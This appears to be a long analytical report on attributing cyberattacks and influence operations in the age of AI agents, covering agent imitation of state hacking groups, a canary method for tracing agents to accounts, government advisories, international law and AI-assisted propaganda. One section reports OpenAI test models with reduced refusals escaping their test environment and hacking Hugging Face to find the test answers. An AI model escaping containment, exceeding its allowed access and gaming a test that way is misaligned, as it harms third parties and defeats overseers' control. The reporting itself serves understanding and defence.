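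The researchers had agents imitate five groups, three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. These agents all used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the same framework. They differed only in their instructions, which the researchers wrote from each group's entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. Each agent attacked two simulated networks, a company with about 20 machines and a military scenario with about 15. An AI defender got a 30-minute head start and worked against the attacker for about five and a half hours. With five groups, two networks and two defender models, there were 20 runs.

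The agents broke into the company network in all ten runs and took full control of between 2 and 12 machines. In the military scenario, the defenders won or the two sides reached a stalemate, mainly because the network's internal barriers kept the agents out. On the company network, Balassone and colleagues counted how many of the techniques they observed appeared in the catalogue entry for the group that the agent was imitating:

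| Group imitated | State | Techniques observed | Found in the group's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russia (SVR) | 41 | 33 (80%) |
| APT28 | Russia (GRU) | 45 | 32 (71%) |
| APT41 | China | 42 | 27 (64%) |
| APT44 | Russia (GRU) | 42 | 25 (60%) |
| Lazarus | North Korea | 38 | 21 (55%) |

All the agents began by scanning the network, listing its services and guessing passwords. The groups differed only later in an attack, and only on the company network. In eight of the ten runs on that network, the agents took over the defenders' management software, which was not suggested in any of the instructions.

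Balassone and colleagues conclude that the agents' imitations were good enough for analysts to mistake them for the real groups, but also that the agents' behaviour was "too generic" to distinguish one group from another. They reconcile these conclusions by stage, with generic behaviour early and some imitation later. Generic attacks would leave analysts unable to name anyone, while good imitations would lead them to name the wrong group.

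The results support the second conclusion much better than the first. The percentages compare each agent only with the group it was told to imitate. Many techniques, such as stealing passwords from a machine's memory, appear in the entries for many groups, so the agent imitating APT28 might have scored nearly as well against the entry for APT41. A fairer test would score every agent against all five entries, or ask experienced analysts to identify which group each agent was imitating. The match also looks much weaker when measured the other way, because the agents used only 4 to 34 percent of the relevant techniques documented for their groups.

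The study also took its instructions and answer key from the same catalogue, so it partly measured whether a model follows instructions. A real analyst would compare an intrusion with private records of a group's past operations, which contain far more than the public entry.

Several other limits matter for attribution:

- None of the agents used custom malware or tricked staff with phishing emails, although these are often what tells real groups apart.
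- No human teams attacked the same networks, so the study can't show that agents resemble one another more than people do. Human attackers also scan networks and share popular tools.
- The researchers used one attacking model and one framework in the main experiment. A preliminary check with another framework covered only two of the groups.
- The same model wrote the first draft of each list of observed techniques, which a person then checked against the logs.

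Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that developed the framework and one of the defender models. The paper's subtitle is "the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution" (TTP stands for tactics, techniques and procedures), a claim too strong for a simulation with 20 runs to support. Even if habitual methods became useless as evidence, investigators would still have servers, targets, timing and secret intelligence. But the general worry is reasonable, because several unrelated groups already use ARTEX, and investigators can't tell them apart by habits that come from ARTEX.

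### Is sophistication still a clue?

Anthropic argued in its September 2026 report that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. Its own cases, including those of the French-speaking activist and the two undergraduates in the Changsha group, give this claim some support.

AI agents could make sophistication much weaker evidence of a state's involvement, even if states remain more skilled on average. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 percent of state operations look sophisticated, but only 5 percent of other attacks do. Sophistication is then 12 times as likely if a state is responsible, and an analyst who began with a 20 percent suspicion of a state would raise it to 75 percent after seeing a sophisticated attack. If agents let 30 percent of other attacks look just as sophisticated, sophistication is only twice as likely for a state, and the analyst's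 suspicion would rise to just 33 percent.

Agents may also increase the number of attackers who aren't working for a state. If they do, the analyst should start below 20 percent, which would reduce the final figure further.

Agents make only some aspects of sophistication easier to achieve, though. They help with speed, breadth and competent code. They help less with staying unnoticed for months, as the laboratory results on evasion suggest, and they can't supply passwords that a spy stole four years earlier. A patient operation that uses old stolen material and goes after one ministry's negotiating papers is still better evidence of a state than a fast attack on 200 organisations. Asking who could use the stolen information also helps, because agents make files easier to steal but don't give criminals a reason to want them.

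An unsophisticated attack has never been good evidence that no state was involved, because states often use simple methods when these work.

### Tracing an agent to an account

Agents also create evidence that human hackers don't, including transcripts, customer accounts at AI companies and thousands of extra entries in the victim's logs. An operator who has avoided mistakes for years may not know everything a new agent framework records.

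The difficulty is that no single party has all of it. The victim sees the agent's actions but not the account behind them, while the AI company sees the account but may not know that anyone was attacked. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect the two, which resembles paying a ransom in marked banknotes:

1. An authorised body, such as a police force, puts distinctive content where it expects the agent to read it. They call this content a canary.
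2. The body notes when the agent reads it.
3. It asks the AI company to search its logs from that short period for the same content.
4. A match identifies the session and the customer account.

If an operator isn't trying to avoid detection, the canary can be an unusual reference number or product name. Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with such canaries. If an operator resists tracing, the researchers use a combination of features, such as the subject and tone of a conversation, that the operator can't remove without also removing information the agent needs for its task. This version also withstood attempts to evade it in their experiments with communication, web and hacking agents.

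The proposal would help most during an attack, because nobody can show the agent anything once it has left. The proposal also depends on the AI company keeping logs and answering honestly. A Chinese company might not help a Western police force trace a Chinese intelligence officer, and an American company might be equally unhelpful to Beijing.

Even a perfect match identifies only an account, which may be stolen or belong to a reseller. Chocron and colleagues accept that existing methods are good enough for individual incidents and say the problem is the number of incidents. Their proposal is therefore more useful against mass fraud than in a major espionage case, where a government can carry out a long investigation and will still need to find out who employed the account holder.

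### What locally run models remove

If attackers run an open-weight model entirely on their own machines, no AI company has a record of their requests or a customer account to investigate. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that the tracing method described above doesn't apply to such attacks. Cases like GTG-1002, which Anthropic found in its own records, would be much harder to discover.

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies rather than running them locally, and these companies have customer accounts and may keep logs. Attackers may also combine local models with commercial ones, as in exploit_agent, so AI companies could still see part of the work.

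Running the model locally removes only the AI company's evidence. The agent still has to connect to the victim, and its commands appear in the victim's logs. The framework may still save a transcript on the attackers' server, as in the Vapor Panda case. The choice of targets remains just as informative.

Chocron and colleagues argue that even malicious operators will keep using commercial services because these offer the best models with the least effort. This fits the cases known so far, but those cases are known partly because AI companies could see them. Operators also have less reason to use commercial services as open-weight models catch up.

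### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, the AI hosting company Hugging Face had an unusually complete record of an attack but still couldn't identify who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Over a weekend, the agents reached several internal clusters and took some internal data and credentials.

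Hugging Face's log contained more than 17,000 events. The company used its own AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face thought the attackers' framework was based on software for security research, but it didn't know which model the agents used. The two possibilities it considered, a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an open-weight model without restrictions, were both wrong.

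On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. No government, criminal or spy had ordered the attack. The company had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

OpenAI had also taken days to connect the attack to its own agents. Its later technical report says the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July.) OpenAI already knew that agents in its tests had been misbehaving. In late June its staff had traced suspicious network activity to the same type of test and decided not to stop it. On 5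 July they took a compromised internal server offline. They did not learn from any of this that the agents had attacked another company.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July. After a new alert the day before, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It then told OpenAI that it had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

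A match between rare, specific items in two sets of records solved the case. The style of the attack could not have identified the source. Thousands of logged actions showed the agents' methods in great detail, but many people could have used similar software in a similar way, so a hundred thousand more actions of the same kind might not have helped.

Without OpenAI's cooperation, even the server name might not have been enough to attribute the intrusion. An investigator who recognised it could have suspected that OpenAI was spying on another AI company, that a hacker had taken over one of OpenAI's servers, or that someone had planted the name. Considering motive would have helped little, since few analysts would have thought of cheating on a test as a reason for a break-in. The sophistication of the attack would also have been misleading, because the agents used previously unknown flaws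 and moved through several systems, which analysts might once have taken as signs of a state.

Hugging Face was right to describe the attack without naming an attacker. It was also right that the agents had acted autonomously, which shows that a victim can understand how an attack worked without knowing who was behind it. The source was identified unusually quickly because OpenAI had its own records and was willing to admit responsibility five days after the disclosure. An intelligence service would not have done so, or helped the victim replace the stolen credentials.

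### The refrigeration attacks

The attacks on European shop refrigeration were technically much simpler, and investigators have publicly attributed only the first of the two waves, in October. On 2 November, the day the second wave began, a spokesperson for Belgium's cybersecurity agency said "it may never be possible to identify them" (Martin, 2026, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*).

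A week later France named the unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard that it held responsible for the October wave, Shahid Kaveh. Martin (2026), in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, describes a five-page report from a centre that brings together ANSSI, the military's cyber command and two intelligence services. It contains something for each step of the attribution:

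- The attackers used servers that had also taken part in reconnaissance of other industrial equipment.
- Investigators found text in Farsi.
- The tools pointed to Shahid Kaveh. American agencies say this is the same group as CyberAv3ngers, which they blame for attacks on industrial equipment in the United States.
- An annex names and pictures the unit's two commanders and the head of the Revolutionary Guard centre that oversees it.

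The last step is the hardest to check. Farsi text can't identify two commanders, so France presumably has other evidence, and the involvement of its intelligence services suggests that they supplied it. The Revolutionary Guard is part of the Iranian state, so if France has identified the right unit, it doesn't need separate proof that a government was paying the hackers. *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (Satter and Stargardter, 2026) reports that officials promised consequences for Iran, so a mistaken attribution would harm France as well.

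The French report doesn't discuss the November wave, which Martin says hit businesses in at least 11 European countries. Two pro-Russian activist groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest Alliance, published a video on 4 November claiming responsibility for the supermarket attacks. DomainTools' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026), dated 13 November, finds the claim consistent with the groups' past attacks on industrial systems. But everything specific in the video had already appeared in the press, and no forensic evidence supports the claim. Even if the groups did carry out the attacks, tracing them to the Russian state would still require evidence that it directed, paid or controlled the groups.

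Romania's national cybersecurity director said he did not suspect a state and described the attacks as technically unsophisticated. A lack of sophistication is weak evidence against state involvement, because France blames a state unit for an equally simple attack. The refrigeration systems were reachable from the internet and still had their default passwords, and DomainTools calls the method "trivial". Almost anyone could have done it, and after three weeks of news coverage many more people knew it was possible. A copycat is therefore a serious possibility for the November wave.

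DomainTools also points out that nobody outside the French government has verified the evidence against Shahid Kaveh. This is a fair criticism of how much the public can know, but the French attribution is still better supported than the activists' video, because France set out several types of evidence and opened a criminal investigation, while the activists gave details that anyone could have found in a newspaper.

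Later coverage has blurred the two waves together. The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026), published on 25 November, attributes attacks across Europe to Shahid Kaveh in its headline, but France's public finding covers only the October attacks in France. The Iranian unit may well have carried out both waves. Matching servers or tools from the two waves would be much better evidence of this than the similarity of the attacks, since anyone could have copied the method.

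The method gives no reason to suspect that AI agents took part in either wave. Trying default passwords on exposed equipment doesn't require an agent. An ordinary script could repeat the attempts, so the number of shops affected doesn't suggest AI either.

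## What governments assert, and what the law asks of them

A government that has worked out who attacked it still has to decide whether to say so in public. France blamed an Iranian unit four weeks after the October attack on refrigeration in French supermarkets. In 2015, the United States did not formally blame China for the theft of about 22 million people's records from its personnel office, although James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect.

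In *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2021), Florian Egloff and Max Smeets treat public attribution as a policy decision. In their framework, officials consider how well they understand the attack and the attacker, along with the geopolitical situation, allies' positions and the legal context. They argue that more public attribution isn't always better, because it carries risks that governments often understand poorly. They think a government should keep to a consistent goal and assess the possible harm case by case.

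Governments often name attackers to deter further attacks. Naming them provides a basis for sanctions or criminal charges, and shows the hackers that they have been identified. The results are discouraging. American prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence in 2018, 2020 and 2024, and Russian hacking continued throughout, though nobody can know how much there would have been without the charges.

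Governments also accuse in groups, which makes it harder for the accused state to punish any one of them. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that Britain and the EU blamed the FSB's Centre 16 for the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy sector. Polish officials had earlier said only that the attack was "likely" the FSB's work. But allies share intelligence, so governments that make the same accusation may all be relying on one investigation.

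A government that withholds evidence to protect its sources can make a sound accusation look weak. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, it said it could not share all its evidence, and many security researchers were unconvinced. The New York Times later reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had been inside North Korean networks for years.

Silence may just mean that the attack was ordinary espionage, which most accusing governments also practise. Clapper said of the stolen personnel records that you had to "kind of salute the Chinese".

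Some governments have traced attacks to the wrong country. In March 2013, malware wiped computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters, and the communications regulator announced that it had come from an internet address in China. The regulator withdrew the claim a day later because the address belonged to a machine inside one of the banks and happened to match one registered in China. The South Korean government eventually blamed North Korea. The bank could check the address against its own network, but a mistaken accusation based on secret intelligence might never be discovered.

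### Forecasts about AI, and findings about attacks

Official statements about AI and hacking mix predictions of what attackers will do with findings about what they have done. British predictions are the easiest to check, because the government ties certain words to ranges of probability. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, included these:

| Wording | Probability | What the NCSC expected by 2027 |
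|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI tools make attackers better at exploiting known flaws |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Skilled attackers use AI automation to evade detection and work at scale |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks |
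| Remote chance | 5% or less | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence |

Of the NCSC's judgements, the one on fully automated attacks has held up least well. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them, using previously unknown flaws. The case may not count, because nobody had built the models as a weapon or aimed them at the company. Even if it does, the NCSC had put the chance of such an attack at 25 to 35 percent, so one occurrence doesn't show that the forecast was bad. The NCSC also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

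In its Annual Review of 3 November 2026, the agency extended the forecast, judging it highly likely that by 2028 China, Russia and other states would "routinely use AI cyber" for geopolitical ends. The word "routinely" is vague, so this forecast will be hard to check. The agency also named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure. Martin reports that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had given a more urgent warning about AI's effect on hacking in June, saying "the timeline is not years, it is months".

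The findings in the same review are less dramatic. At large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. In the review's page *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but thinks it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

Another British finding concerns state sponsorship rather than AI. In a lecture, the agency's head, Richard Horne, said it had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75 percent were linked to state actors. RUSI, the think tank that hosted the lecture, made a stronger claim in its headline, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The headline replaced "linked to" with "behind" and applied the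 figure to all attacks on UK infrastructure, not just the incidents the agency had managed.

The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks on 24 November, which is also a finding, though the agency gave no number. Three weeks earlier, Martin was still reporting no matching rise in overall exploitation. Both can be right if attackers are switching to AI faster than they are increasing their attacks. The NCSC's account also depends on what victims report. Martin notes the agency's view that current agent frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but attacks using quieter ones would be missing from that account.

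### The American advisories

American agencies published three notices in three weeks. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dated 13 November, attributes campaigns since at least August to "a variety of malicious cyber actors". Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, describes the users as cybercriminals and nation-states. That description is fair, given what Microsoft and CrowdStrike had already published about Chinese groups, but it isn't a new finding about any particular country.

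Much of the FBI alert repeats research by others. Its figures for the ConnectWise attacks are the ones Microsoft had reported, so they don't confirm Microsoft's measurements.

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), issued on 1 December, is better evidence that such attacks are happening, because the agency itself had responded to "numerous incidents". The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators. Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts, which also described familiar attacks that now move faster.

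The FBI issued *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) on 5 December. The title uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence because an executive order directs agencies to make that substitution, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The notice covers ARTEX and similar frameworks. It dates the campaigns to "at least October 2026", but such attacks must have begun earlier, since the FBI itself had traced ARTEX campaigns to August.

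Skinner adds that the FBI did not identify who was responsible. The public attributions of particular ARTEX campaigns to Chinese groups therefore still depend on Microsoft and CrowdStrike. The agencies may know more, but they didn't need to name a culprit in a warning meant to get people to install updates.

### China's accusation over the Asian Winter Games

China also accuses the United States of hacking, and its accusations should be questioned in the same way. On 3 April 2025, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center reported 270,167 attacks from abroad on the information systems of the Asian Winter Games, which Harbin had hosted that February. It traced about 63 percent of them to American addresses.

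On 15 April, Harbin's police offered a reward for help catching three named people who, they said, worked for the NSA. They also accused the University of California and Virginia Tech of involvement. According to the police, the hackers targeted athletes' registration data and infrastructure in the surrounding province, and sent encrypted data to Windows computers, possibly to activate hidden backdoors.

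The attack count is weak evidence against the NSA. Automated scanning reaches almost everything on the internet, and anyone can rent an American server. The police also said that the NSA had hidden behind rented servers in Europe and Asia. If so, we can learn little about what the agency did from the share of traffic from American addresses. The three names are more specific, but the authorities published nothing an outsider could use to connect the names to the attacks.

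Chinese state media also quoted security specialists who said the attackers had used AI agents, partly because some of the code looked as if a model had written it during the attack. The investigators released no transcript of an agent at work, and no malware containing requests to a model, of the kind CERT-UA released for LAMEHUG. The timing also casts doubt on the claim, because AISI found that no model it tested could complete an expert-level hacking challenge before April 2025, two months after the Games. The claim is unsupported but possible, since an agent could still have handled simple reconnaissance in February, and the NSA might have had better models than the public did.

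The US embassy in Beijing did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment. Intelligence agencies seldom discuss such accusations, so the lack of an answer is weak evidence for or against this one.

Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 has a similar weakness, since it named China without publishing evidence for the link. American indictments of Russian officers give far more detail, including dates, accounts and messages, but they are also allegations, and no court has tested them while the defendants stay in Russia. China has sometimes published more detail than it did over the Games. In October 2025, when it accused the NSA of breaking into its National Time Service Centre, it released a technical report describing 42 hacking tools.

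### What governments say about their own use

The United States has disclosed more about its offensive use of AI than China or Israel has, mainly because Congress has to approve the money. A July 2025 law provided $250 million to expand the AI work of Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence organisation. Cyber Command's 2026 budget request included $5 million for a new AI project that includes work on vulnerabilities and exploits.

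Forbes reported in November 2025 that Cyber Command had also signed a contract worth up to $12.6 million with a start-up called Twenty. The company advertised that it could turn weeks of manual work into continuous operations against hundreds of targets at once, which is close to what CrowdStrike later caught Vapor Panda doing. The contract and the advertising show an intention to use agents, but they don't show whether Cyber Command has used one in a real operation, or against whom.

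China's public statements are more general. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and when it created a military Cyberspace Force in 2024, it said the force's job was to defend China's networks. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, identified 343 AI-related contracts among the Chinese military's published equipment purchases for 2020. Some were for information and electronic warfare, but all of them predate today's AI agents.

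In November 2023, Israel's military described how AI helps it produce bombing targets quickly. It has said much less about hacking, and Israeli officials rarely acknowledge particular cyber operations, let alone describe the part AI played in them.

Legal reviews might have filled some of these gaps. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether new weapons would be lawful. The protocol doesn't require them to publish these reviews, and of the three countries only China has joined it. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) write in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that no state has disclosed such a review of an AI-driven cyber tool. They propose that parliamentary oversight bodies receive reports on individual operations within 72 hours of approval. They concluded that at most one of the six bodies they examined in democracies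 could lawfully receive such a report in that time, so most legislators may know as little as the public does.

This silence distorts the public record of AI-run attacks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike are American and have little incentive to expose their own government's operations. Chinese firms have the opposite bias. The number of published cases therefore partly reflects where the investigators are based.

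### When a state answers for an attack

The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as an army or an intelligence service (Article 4), and for what other people do on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8). The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, applies both rules to cyber operations. It isn't binding, but government lawyers use it widely.

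A state's control over a group is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. As Malik and colleagues explain, the court held that a state must have effective control of a particular operation to be responsible for it, and that financing, organising and equipping a group, and even choosing its targets, was not enough. The term "state-sponsored", as analysts use it, is therefore broader than legal responsibility. A ministry that buys stolen files from a hacking company has sponsored the company in the ordinary sense but may not be legally responsible for the break-in.

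If Vapor Panda's operator is an intelligence officer, the operation is attributable to the state under Article 4. If the operator works for a contractor, someone would have to show that the state instructed, directed or controlled the operation. The two undergraduates in the Changsha group would be harder still to connect to a government, even if that government had bought their data.

A state is legally responsible for an operation only if the operation is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. No general rule of international law forbids spying, so the Vapor Panda intrusions could be attributable to China without being unlawful. Governments disagree about when an intrusion becomes unlawful. France said in 2019 that a state's cyberattack on French systems violates its sovereignty, while Britain's attorney general had argued a year earlier that international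 law has no specific rule to that effect.

The law requires little of a government that only makes an accusation. The same British attorney general said that states have no legal duty to publish their evidence. In 2015 a group of UN experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that accusations "should be substantiated", but their report isn't binding. A government takes a greater legal risk if it retaliates with measures that would normally be illegal. These are lawful only against a state that was responsible, so a government that gets the attribution wrong has itself broken the law.

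### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Suppose an intelligence service tells an agent to copy files from a foreign ministry, and the agent then breaks into a hospital on the same network and shuts it down. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the conduct of an organ acting in its official capacity, even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys orders. The drafters had disobedient people in mind, but the most natural way to apply the rule to an agent is to treat it as a tool of the officer who launched it. The state would then be responsible for the attack on the hospital even though nobody ordered it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result, because neither Article 4 nor Article 8 depends on whether a person or a machine carried out the act.

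The state might call the hospital attack a malfunction and plead force majeure, which can excuse an act that an unforeseen event made unavoidable. The excuse fails if the state accepted the risk, and after the Hugging Face intrusion it would be hard to claim that nobody expected agents to stray. The state might do better to argue that it breached no obligation. Unlawful intervention in another country's affairs, for example, involves coercion, and many lawyers think coercion has to be intended.

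Using contractors makes it harder to establish a state's responsibility. According to the commission's commentary, a state that had effective control of an operation is responsible for it even if the contractor ignored particular instructions. A state that merely gave lawful instructions doesn't generally bear the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully. When a contractor gives an agent a broad goal and the agent picks the targets, a victim may struggle to show that the state controlled that particular intrusion, which gives governments a reason to distance themselves from how agents are used.

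Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language to make responsibility clearer, but it could weaken the existing rule. Under their proposal, a state is responsible for an autonomous system's actions "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation". The hospital attack falls outside those parameters, so the new provision might not cover it, whereas Article 7 probably would. The proposal also excuses a state if the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits and the state kept enough human control, as measured by a score the researchers devised.

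Punishing an individual would be harder than holding the state responsible. Malik and colleagues cite the Blaškić case, in which judges at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that knowing of just any risk is not enough to make a commander liable. The International Criminal Court uses a looser test and can convict a military commander who "should have known", but only of crimes within its jurisdiction, such as war crimes. A commander may get no warning from an agent that acts in seconds.

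Malik and colleagues also describe the spread of the Chinese group Volt Typhoon through American infrastructure as "AI-driven". But when Microsoft exposed the group in May 2023, it described hands-on-keyboard activity, meaning people typing commands. Legal arguments about autonomy need cases in which someone has shown that the agent rather than its operator made the decision.

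## Evidence on influence operations

Investigators can often prove that an intrusion worked, because files have left the network or a turbine has stopped. It is much harder to prove that an influence operation worked, because its target is what people believe or do. Reports tend to count whatever is easiest to count, so it helps to keep three quantities apart:

- output, meaning the articles, posts and accounts an operation produces;
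- reach, meaning how many real people see them;
- effect, meaning how far those people change their beliefs or behaviour.

AI makes propaganda very easy to produce. It helps much less with reaching an audience, as Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, argued in 2024 in remarks carried by LAist. Propagandists still have to put their content in front of people in a way that seems credible.

Before he joined OpenAI, Nimmo designed the Breakout Scale, which both OpenAI and Anthropic use to grade influence operations. In Category One, the content stays within one community on one platform. The middle categories cover its spread to other platforms and into the news media. In Category Five, a prominent person has amplified it, and Category Six is mainly for operations that prompt a policy response or other concrete action. Below Category Six, the scale measures how far a story spread more than what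 effect it had.

### Which uses of agents investigators have seen

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper that *Science* published in 2026, gives the fullest projection of what agents could do for propagandists. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying tone and content, adapt in real time to how people respond, need little human supervision, and can work across platforms.

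In influence operations, investigators have most often seen AI used to write in many voices. In a Kenyan case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, a single user had Claude write batches of exactly 50 posts meant to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens.

Documented uses of AI also include running accounts and choosing audiences. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a commercial platform aimed at Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts on X. The platform used census and electoral data to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its dashboard recorded millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify this figure, which came from the seller's own software.

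Operations that adapt to replies are rarer, and the known examples are small. People working for media outlets of the MEK, an Iranian opposition group in exile, had an agent read about 8,400 posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. In a China-linked case, an operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to translate replies and draft messages over several days while trying to recruit informants in Syria. This was intelligence work, but the same ability to respond to people would also be useful for propaganda.

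The remaining claims by Schroeder and colleagues are projections. They expect that one operator could run thousands of personas that coordinate among themselves, test millions of small variations on a message and spread the ones that work. They also expect swarms of these personas to stay in online communities for long periods and gradually shift what members consider normal. They call their predictions of harm to democracy "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms are run.

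No operation in the OpenAI and Anthropic reports clearly has all five features of a swarm. The MEK operation comes closest, because its agents kept long-term memories and produced content without a person directing each session. But a human committee approved the material, and Anthropic could not establish how centralized control of the campaign was.

### OpenAI's two false fronts

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the Russian campaign in Category Five and the Iranian one in Category Four. OpenAI had not previously reported a campaign it considered high-impact.

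The Russian operators ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, under the fake persona Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These researchers, rather than an AI model, seem to have written much of what the centre published.

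According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to prepare scripts for fake audio recordings and forged leaks, but AI-generated fakes were a minority of the workload. One fake recording had Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. Another, released during protests in Bolivia in May, had a water company employee warning that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued a denial.

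One of those reports described the campaign's most far-reaching success, in which the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. A Polish news report about the event then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's supporters from entry.

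According to NPR, OpenAI considers this the widest-reaching operation it has found because a political figure responded in public. The story did travel far, but a response from one politician, who may already have been inclined to believe it, can raise an operation's rating even if few people saw the original fake. The rating doesn't show that anyone in Peru or Poland thought worse of Ukraine afterwards.

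OpenAI also found that the operators had taken credit for events they did not cause. Staff who report to a boss have a reason to exaggerate. The Peruvian news story and the Bolivian denial are therefore better evidence than the operators' own reports, though they show only that the material circulated. An AI agent's summary may be similarly unreliable and describe a break-in that never happened.

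The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles under their names, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles, including republished copies, in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The number of different articles is probably lower. Even with every copy counted, each invented journalist averaged about one article a month, which is not unusual for a freelancer.

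OpenAI describes the outlets as small to medium, but CyberScoop's opening paragraph, which covers both campaigns, refers to "mainstream news publications". One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though most followers of a page don't read any given article. NPR adds that one of the false journalists appeared on the American site Daily Kos, in a community section where anyone can post without prior review. The operation also got articles past editors, which is harder. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the false journalists at the Middle East Monitor, a British site.

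The same operators produced batches of comments for social media, which attracted few likes, views or replies. The comments and the articles came from the same people and the same AI model, so the difference in reach probably came from the outlets, which already had readers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. AI may therefore increase reach indirectly, by helping foreign writers get published in such outlets.

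OpenAI did not show that a state sponsored either campaign. It thought the Iranian campaign looked like the work of a firm for hire. It linked the Russian one only tentatively to Politology, an organisation described as a successor to the influence arm of the Wagner mercenary group.

### The state link in Anthropic's nine cases

Anthropic's September report cites an assessment that Politology came under the control of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, in late 2023. If that assessment and OpenAI's tentative link are both correct, the Latin American campaign was state-sponsored. But both are judgements by outsiders, and the combined conclusion is less certain than either.

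The report covers nine influence cases, and Anthropic shows a link to a state in four:

| Case | Link to a state | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | Directed by Russia, through Politology | Four |
| Writers for Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Russian state media | None given |
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Named Iranian state institutions | Three |
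| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates, high confidence | Three |
| French advertising agency with about 70 false news sites | None found; clients unknown | Two |
| Platform aimed at Malaysian voters | None shown; a Turkish company sold it | Two |
| False news for supporters of Bangladesh's Awami League | None found | Three |
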